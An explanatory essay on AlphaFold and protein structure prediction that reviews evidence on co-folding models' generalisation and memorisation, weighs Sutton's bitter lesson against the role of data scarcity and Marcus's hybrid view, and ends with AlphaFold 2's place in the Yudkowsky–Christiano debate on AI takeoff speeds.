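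The experimental evidence on how proteins fold is uncertain. Pathways depend on temperature and acidity, specialists disagree about some of the proteins, and *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* (2025) reports a lack of measured three-dimensional structures for intermediates. Even so, a program that simulated folding should do better than a formula based on chain length. Poor pathway predictions are compatible with Roney and Ovchinnikov's hypothesis, because a score can be accurate near the final structure and wrong elsewhere. Outeiral and colleagues suggest something similar about the programs they tested.

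### Altered binding sites and sequences

Researchers have since tested AlphaFold 3 and similar models on inputs that rarely occur in natural proteins. These models handle alignments and produce coordinates differently from AlphaFold 2, so the results may not apply to it.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, damaged the sites where small molecules bind to proteins. In the protein CDK2, they replaced the 11 residues that touch ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. They ran the altered protein through AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom. They also simulated the physics of each version to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

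| Replacement for the 11 residues | ATP bound in simulation | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four models place ATP correctly |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | All four keep it in place |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0% | Two keep it in the pocket, two shift it |
| Residues with very different size and polarity | 0% | All four leave it at the original site |

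ATP often stays bound in the simulation of the glycine test too, which weakens the test as evidence. The other two replacements leave no room for ATP, and several of the predicted structures have overlapping atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, but three of the four models made similar errors on MEK1 with a drug-like molecule, neither of which was in that data.

Masters and colleagues repeated the test with AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. With the natural proteins, 78% of its confident predictions placed the molecule within 2 Å of its true position. After the replacements, between 42% and 52% still put it there. The replacements therefore changed AlphaFold 3's placement of the molecule in some cases, but often did not.

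One likely reason is that changing 11 residues barely affects the search for related proteins, so the alignment gives the network nearly the same evolutionary evidence as before. The test may therefore show how heavily AlphaFold 3 relies on that evidence relative to the input sequence, as well as what it has failed to learn about physics.

*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. The researchers changed between 5% and 70% of the residues in 200 proteins newer than AlphaFold 3's training data, choosing replacements likely to disrupt the structure. With 40% changed, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the original fold for single-chain proteins on average. ESMFold, which uses no alignment, departed from its original predictions after far fewer changes. No one has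 determined the real structures of these mutants, so ESMFold's greater sensitivity does not mean its predictions were right.

Feldman and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold 3 relies on memorised structures. But proteins with and without relatives in the training data showed the same stability, which dependence on the alignment would explain at least as well. AlphaFold 3's confidence was higher when the PDB already held a similar structure, which is better evidence of memorisation. For single chains, the correlation was 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation in confidence.

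### Unfamiliar ligands

Predicting how ligands bind is a clearer test of generalisation, because there is no evolutionary alignment for a drug molecule. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, assembled Runs N' Poses, a set of 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after the training data for AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 ended in September 2021. They rated each complex by whether the training data contained a similar ligand in a similar position in a similar pocket. All four models succeeded much more often when it did.

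When Škrinjar and colleagues gave a conventional docking program the true shape of the protein, it did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, so the unfamiliar ones were not physically harder. On the most familiar complexes, they nearly matched AlphaFold 3 by copying the ligand's position from the most similar training complex and adjusting it slightly. That method had an unfair advantage, though, because they chose which complex to copy by comparing candidates with the true answer. Boltz-2 generalised no better than Boltz-1, despite training on over 25,000 more PDB entries.

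These findings also qualify AlphaFold 3's lead over docking programs. The evidence for that lead comes largely from a benchmark called PoseBusters, where 87% of the complexes closely resemble something in the training data.

*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. It tested the models on 489 unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of their measured positions, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for a docking program. AlphaFold 3's accuracy did not depend on how closely a ligand resembled those in its training data.

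To measure similarity, Kim and colleagues compared the chemical structures of the ligands, while Škrinjar and colleagues also compared their positions in the pocket. A molecule with new chemistry can still bind in the same way as known ones, and Mac1 was already a known protein, with up to 326 of the group's earlier molecules for it public before the models' training data ended. The models did poorly when the protein changed shape. A loop of Mac1 swings open by about 8 Å in 20 of the structures, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. It predicted four of the 19 cases in which the backbone twists.

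Škrinjar and colleagues credit AlphaFold 2 with real generalisation to proteins that have no relatives of known structure, and attribute this to co-evolutionary signals from billions of sequences. They contrast it with AlphaFold 3 and its imitators. These models kept the triangle operations but were still unreliable on unfamiliar ligands, for which they had few structures and no evolutionary record.

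## What the result does and does not show about general methods

People on opposite sides of the debate about general methods cite AlphaFold. Jumper calls AlphaFold 2 the opposite of the bitter lesson, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus presents it as a success for combining neural networks with older kinds of AI. Latent Space titled its interview with Alex Rives about ESMFold2 "The Bitter Lesson is Coming for Proteins". People disagree partly because Sutton's claim is often stated loosely.

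### Sutton's argument

Sutton bases the bitter lesson on four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. Doing so always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run it stops helping and can even hold back progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

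His examples span several decades. In 1997 a chess program built on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, disappointing researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods called hidden Markov models beat entries that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced methods that searched images for edges and other hand-chosen features.

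Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. Researchers who plan around the computers they have can do little to improve their results except add knowledge. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available. Built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method and make the extra computation harder to use, and working on it takes time away from search and learning. Sutton grants that the two approaches need not conflict, but thinks they usually do in practice.

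### The argument from AlphaFold 2

To refute Sutton with AlphaFold 2, one has to argue something like this:

1. If Sutton is right, general methods should beat specialised ones at predicting protein structures.
2. AlphaFold 2 won CASP14 by a wide margin.
3. AlphaFold 2 was a specialised method competing against more general ones.
4. The knowledge built into AlphaFold 2 caused the win.
5. General methods with more computation have not overtaken it since.
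6. Sutton is therefore wrong, at least about proteins.

The CASP14 result is well established, since the test was blind and AlphaFold 2 remained accurate on thousands of later structures. The other premises are all open to question.

### How long the long run is

Sutton's account does not imply that a general method should have won in 2020. He says that built-in knowledge always helps at first, and in his examples general methods sometimes took decades to win, whereas AlphaFold 2 won only six years ago.

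Without a deadline, the bitter lesson is hard to refute, because a defender can always say that the general method needs more time. It is easier to test as a claim about rates of improvement. Suppose the error of each method falls as a power of the computation C:

General: a / C^α

Specialised: b / C^β

If the specialised method starts ahead, the general one overtakes it only if α is larger than β, and the curves cross at

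C* = (a / b)^(1 / (α − β))

Brehmer and colleagues fitted such curves to a standard and an equivariant transformer in their experiment with colliding objects. Extrapolated, the curves cross at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times their largest run, but this estimate is extremely sensitive to the exponents. If the gap measured at the largest run is held fixed, doubling the difference between the exponents moves the crossing to 10²³ operations, and halving it moves the crossing to 10³⁵. The measurements can't rule out either figure or show that the curves cross at all. Even if the bitter lesson is true of this problem, it may make no difference to a laboratory choosing a method today.

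No one has published a similar pair of curves for AlphaFold 2 and a plain network. Some evidence supports Sutton's further claim that built-in knowledge eventually becomes an obstacle. For example, DeepMind dropped AlphaFold 2's frames partly because they were hard to extend to drug molecules. The triangle operations were not an obstacle, since AlphaFold 3 uses them almost unchanged for DNA, RNA and small molecules.

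### What counts as a general method

AlphaFold 2's main rivals were also specialized methods, and in some ways they relied more on hand-made components. Before CASP14, according to Jumper and colleagues, the leading approach used a network to predict distances and then a separate heuristic system to build the structure. A few groups had trained networks to predict coordinates directly, but these were less accurate than the traditional hand-crafted pipelines. AlphaFold 2 also predicted coordinates directly, and it was more accurate than those pipelines. Its designers describe its components as learning from the PDB "with minimal imposition of handcrafted features". Seen this way, CASP14 resembles Sutton's own examples, because a learned system replaced stages that people had designed.

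But in the same sentence, Jumper and colleagues also credit a physical and geometric inductive bias. Whether AlphaFold 2 counts for or against Sutton's argument therefore depends partly on whether one classifies attention layers arranged around triangles of residues as a general method or as domain-specific design.

Sutton's essay gives no clear rule for deciding which methods count as general. He says approvingly that modern vision networks use only convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", but later advises against building in simple ideas about space or symmetries. Convolution builds in one such idea, that neighbouring pixels belong together. If convolution still counts as general, it is reasonable to count triangle multiplication too, because it works on many kinds of molecule and even on a small arithmetic task. The case for the frames in AlphaFold 2's structure module is much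 weaker, because they depend on the three backbone atoms that every amino acid has.

Sutton also describes general methods as those that continue to improve as computation grows. By that standard, the assumptions built into a component matter less than whether it limits further gains. Triangle multiplication has not been an obvious limit so far, since ESMFold2 uses it and became more accurate as its language model was trained with more computation.

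Sutton's own standard may be stricter than that of people who cite him. Dwarkesh reports in *Richard Sutton* that Sutton called large language models a dead end in a September 2025 interview. As Dwarkesh reconstructs his view, these models can't learn on the job, and systems that can learn continually will replace them. Neither AlphaFold 2 nor ESMFold2 would meet that requirement, because both stop learning when their training ends.

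Andrews, writing on the idea of theory-free machine learning, argues that successful inductive inference always requires background assumptions. If that is right, no successful method is free of assumptions, and methods differ only in how much they assume and where the assumptions enter. SimpleFold's layers are plain, for example, but it still gets evolutionary information from a language model and geometry from its training structures.

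Winsberg, in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, treats AlphaFold as a breakthrough that came from vast datasets and no simple, elegant theory. AlphaFold 2's designers did not have a simple theory of folding. But "vast" describes the sequence databases much better than the archive of structures, and the designers used what they knew about evolution and geometry to help the model learn more from those structures.

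### Computation cannot replace experiments

DeepMind's ablations can't show how much of AlphaFold 2's success came from built-in knowledge, because every version kept a good deal of it. Jumper's case against the bitter lesson rests mainly on the limits of data. In the Machine Learning Street Talk interview, he says his team did so much specialised work because its data were finite, and adds that language models have since run into the same limit because the internet is finite too.

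Sutton's explanation of the bitter lesson concerns computation, but other people often add data. For example, *The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes the lesson as a claim about general-purpose methods that scale with both. The paper argues that inductive biases help in kernel engineering, the writing of low-level programs that run on AI chips. In protein structure prediction, cheaper computation does not produce more experimental structures to train on.

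| Field | Where further examples come from |
|---|---|
| Chess and Go | The computer plays more games, and the rules decide who won |
| Speech and vision | People make more recordings and photographs |
| Protein sequences | Biologists sequence more DNA |
| Protein structures | Experimenters spend a year or more on each |

In Go, computation produces new examples with correct labels. AlphaFold 2's self-distillation also produces new examples, but their labels are a network's own predictions, and there is no equivalent of the rules of Go for identifying the wrong ones.

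At Jumper's figure of $100,000 per structure, the 140,000 structures available to AlphaFold 2 cost about $14 billion. A hundred times as many would cost $1.4 trillion. He estimates that the archive now holds around 200,000 structures, about 40% more. At that rate of growth, a hundredfold increase would take most of a century. It is not well established that AlphaFold 2's ideas were worth a hundredfold increase in data, but even a tenfold gain would be worth about $126 billion in additional experiments.

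Specialised design can reduce the training data needed in other fields too. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes a system by the computer scientist Jiayuan Mao that answers questions about objects in images, such as whether one object is behind another. It uses a neural network to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to reason about them. A pure neural network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. Mao's system needs a tenth as many to do the same, and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many.

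Jumper's considered view is milder than his slogan. He thinks the bitter lesson does not mean that researchers should stop working on architecture, but he recommends humility about what to put in the code and what to leave to the data. He calls it seductive to think that designers must make a place in the code for every ability a system will need. Language models acquired many such abilities just by becoming very good at predicting the next word. Jumper's recommendation is close to Sutton's advice to build systems that can discover things, rather than systems that contain what people have already discovered.

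### An experiment with plentiful data

Keivan (2026) makes a similar argument about scarce data in a talk that compares AlphaFold with the history of astronomy. Kepler had accurate data on only six planets. He looked for a physical cause of their motion and found that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. In 1772 Johann Bode promoted a simpler rule for the distances alone, now usually written as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, with the Earth's distance as the unit. It correctly predicted Ceres and Uranus, but it puts Neptune at 38.8 when the true figure is 30.1. Assumptions can thus help people find a general rule from a few data points, but they can also lead to a wrong rule that fits the data well.

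Keivan calculates that AlphaFold 2 had 0.38 training tokens per parameter, whereas one well-known study recommends about 20 for language models. The comparison is loose, because an amino acid with a measured position carries different information from a word. AlphaFold 3 reaches 20, but only by including AlphaFold 2's predictions in its training data.

Keivan trained several networks to predict how three bodies move under gravity, to test whether built-in structure still helps when data are plentiful. A simulator supplied 20 million examples, and each network had about 37,000 parameters. A graph network, which represents the effect of each body on every other, beat a plain transformer. It also beat networks with more specific physics built in, including one designed around the conservation of energy.

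Keivan then gave the transformer about a million parameters and three times as much data. The graph network was still more accurate over the first ten seconds, the period covered by the training examples, but the transformer was more accurate after that. This looks like the bitter lesson on a small scale, although the transformer had more than ten times as many parameters as the graph network and received eight past positions instead of only the current one. Some of the transformer's predictions still plainly violated physics. The experiment suggests that a general network can catch up when data are easy to produce, but protein structures are hard to obtain.

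### The case for scale

Protein sequences are much easier to get than structures, so Rives has good reason to expect more from scale. His team trained ESMC on 2.8 billion sequences, and the model's ability to predict contacts kept improving with more computation. The team continued to work without alignments after AlphaFold 2's success, which Latent Space attributes to the team's belief in scale. Working without alignments also suits antibodies, which lack a useful evolutionary record of how they bind their targets.

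In Biohub's announcement, Rives says that researchers can now use a computer to design the surfaces where proteins bind, make the proteins, and find in laboratory tests that they work as predicted. This is good evidence that the system is useful outside the benchmarks. The designs depend on both the language model and the specialised structure predictor, so the tests do not show which of them is responsible for the success.

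So far, scale has replaced the alignment more successfully than it has replaced the processing of residue pairs. One would expect this if computation helps most where examples are plentiful. A language model can learn evolutionary patterns from billions of sequences, but the geometry has to come from a much smaller set of structures, from the architecture, or from another network's predictions.

### When later systems remove the special parts

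AlphaFold 3 dropped equivariance, Pairmixer dropped triangle attention, and SimpleFold dropped the pair representation. A supporter of Sutton can see this as the usual pattern, in which built-in knowledge helps at first and then becomes unnecessary.

The claim that general methods can replace domain-specific design seems largely right for equivariance but premature for the pair representation, because systems without one have generally been less accurate, especially at predicting how proteins bind to each other. The history also differs from Sutton's examples. A Go program that learns by playing itself needs no games from earlier programs, but SimpleFold learned mostly from structures that AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold had predicted, and it was less accurate when trained without them.

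DeepMind also used ablations of the specialised AlphaFold 2 to decide what it could remove when designing AlphaFold 3. It might have found the simpler design without building the more complicated system first.

A fairer test of Sutton's prediction would be to train a plain network only on experimental structures and raw sequences, with no limit on computation, and see whether it matched the specialised systems. The training data would have to exclude predictions from AlphaFold 2 and its descendants.

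### Marcus's case for hybrid systems

In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward* (October 2024), Marcus called the chemistry prize the first Nobel, as far as he could tell, "for Neurosymbolic AI", which combines neural networks with symbolic AI, the kind that works with explicit rules and logic. He pointed out that AlphaFold 2 places a custom-built network inside a good deal of classical machinery for search and for combining information, rather than using a single huge network to get from a sequence to a structure.

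Marcus has argued for such combinations for decades. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview with Hoffmann, he recalls a 1998 experiment in which he trained small neural networks to copy even numbers written in binary. The networks could copy some new even numbers but consistently failed on odd ones. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so the training examples never required a 1 in the last place. A program with an explicit instruction to copy the input would have copied the odd numbers correctly. Marcus concludes that neural networks generalize well between their training examples but poorly beyond them.

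His description of AlphaFold 2 is partly right. Conventional programs search for related sequences before the network runs and repair the bonds afterwards, but a single network turns the aligned sequences into coordinates. Jumper and colleagues call this end-to-end structure prediction, and removing the end-to-end training signal appears to have been one of the most damaging ablations.

The search programs are also a questionable example of symbolic AI because they rely on hidden Markov models, the statistical method that Sutton says outperformed methods based on built-in knowledge in speech recognition. Whether AlphaFold 2 counts as neurosymbolic depends on how the term is defined, and Scientific American calls that definition blurry.

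The specialised designs of AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 have not overcome the weakness that Marcus found in 1998. AlphaFold 2 does poorly on proteins that switch folds, and AlphaFold 3 often leaves a molecule in a binding site that no longer has room for it. Marcus could reply that these systems need more explicit rules. A strict rule against overlapping atoms would prevent some of AlphaFold 3's errors, but the system would still have to find the right answer among the physically possible ones.

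Sutton has not changed his mind. He told *Nature* that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Critics in the same article point to Stockfish, the best chess program, which combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of possible moves. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling considers the argument a distraction and says she will use anything that makes her robots better.

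### What proteins had that other problems lack

Similar successes are rare in other sciences, although one might expect many if specialised design was enough to produce AlphaFold 2. Keivan explains this rarity partly by the shortage of data at the frontier of knowledge, and partly by the need for people who understand both the science and neural network design.

Protein structure prediction was also unusually well suited to deep learning. Experimenters had spent decades depositing structures in one public archive. Billions of protein sequences, which biologists could collect cheaply for other reasons, contained evolutionary evidence about those structures. Most of the proteins in the archive also have one main shape, so a network could learn to predict a single structure for each.

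The results for drug-like molecules suggest that AlphaFold's geometric design was not enough without plentiful structural and evolutionary data. AlphaFold 3 kept the triangle operations, but on the broadest test it was much less reliable with unfamiliar complexes, for which it had few structures and no evolutionary record.

The field also had a reliable way to measure progress. Most new ideas in machine learning fail, so a team needs to find out quickly which ones help. The archive provided proteins for routine testing, and CASP provided a blind check on the team's own results. In a field without such tests, researchers might build in wrong assumptions and not find out for years, as Bode's followers did.

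### How much one case can prove

AlphaFold 2's win does little to decide between Sutton's account and its main rival, because it fits both. The rival view is that built-in knowledge keeps its advantage wherever labelled data stay scarce. Suppose someone considers the two views equally likely. They might put the probability of a specialised winner in 2020 at 90% if the rival view is true and 80% if Sutton's is, since Sutton also expects built-in knowledge to help at first. Learning of AlphaFold 2's win would then raise their probability for the rival view from 50% to only 53%.

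A plain network that matched the best specialised systems without using their predictions would be much more informative. If that result had a 60% chance of occurring by 2035 under Sutton's view and a 10% chance under the other view, observing it would lower the probability of the other view from 50% to 14%. These probabilities are made up for illustration.

Sutton's evidence has a similar weakness, because it comes from four fields in which people or computers could produce more examples fairly easily. His essay is therefore weaker evidence about problems in which every label requires an experiment. AlphaFold 2 is not a random sample of specialised systems either, since people discuss it because it succeeded. A fair assessment of specialised design would include the systems for other scientific problems that failed or that a simpler network soon overtook.

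AlphaFold 2 is only one success, but it is enough to refute the sweeping claim that building human knowledge into a system wastes researchers' time. Sutton calls that effort counterproductive and "a colossal waste" of their time in speech and game-playing systems. This would be a poor description of AlphaFold 2 even if a plain network surpassed it tomorrow, because its predictions are already widely used. DeepMind has published more than 200 million predicted structures, and Machine Learning Street Talk puts the number of AlphaFold users at over three million. Sutton may be right about which methods win in the end, but building a specialised system in the meantime could still be worthwhile.

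### AlphaFold 2 in forecasts of AI progress

AlphaFold 2 has also served as evidence about how suddenly AI might advance. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI's effects to grow fairly smoothly. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, thinks much more abrupt change is possible.

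In his essay, Christiano asks for historical examples of a missing ingredient that suddenly made a technology work. Yudkowsky offers AlphaFold 2 as one of several. He accepts that most of its pieces probably had precedents, and attributes the jump to DeepMind's rare ability to combine so many of them. He also argues that a precursor can contain much of a later system's technology but have little of its impact. AlphaFold 1 came first, but only AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of determining protein structures.

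The record supports the claim that AlphaFold 2 was a large jump. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, written soon after the contest, AlQuraishi judged AlphaFold 1 to be faster than usual academic progress but still in line with it, and AlphaFold 2 to be very different. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were surprised less by the result than by how early it came. Since early 2019 they had put the chance of a protein-folding breakthrough by 2031 above 80%, although AlphaFold 2 did not meet the question's strict criteria.

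AlphaFold 2's design also supports part of Christiano's view. He writes in his essay that past AI applications have depended relatively little on single key insights, which fits Jumper's account of many medium-sized improvements. Christiano also argues in the exchange that progress is easier in areas where people have spent little money. He expects enormous investment in the technologies that lead to transformative AI, which would leave fewer easy gains for any one laboratory. He makes this argument about Go, but it could also apply to protein structure prediction, where most groups were academic until DeepMind arrived.

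Yudkowsky also says that events have refuted the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI progress to be smooth and domain-specific. AlphaFold 2 is reasonable evidence against smooth progress, at least in one field, but poor evidence against domain specificity, because it was built for one task and could do nothing else. GPT-3, a language model Yudkowsky mentions alongside it, supports that part of his argument much better.
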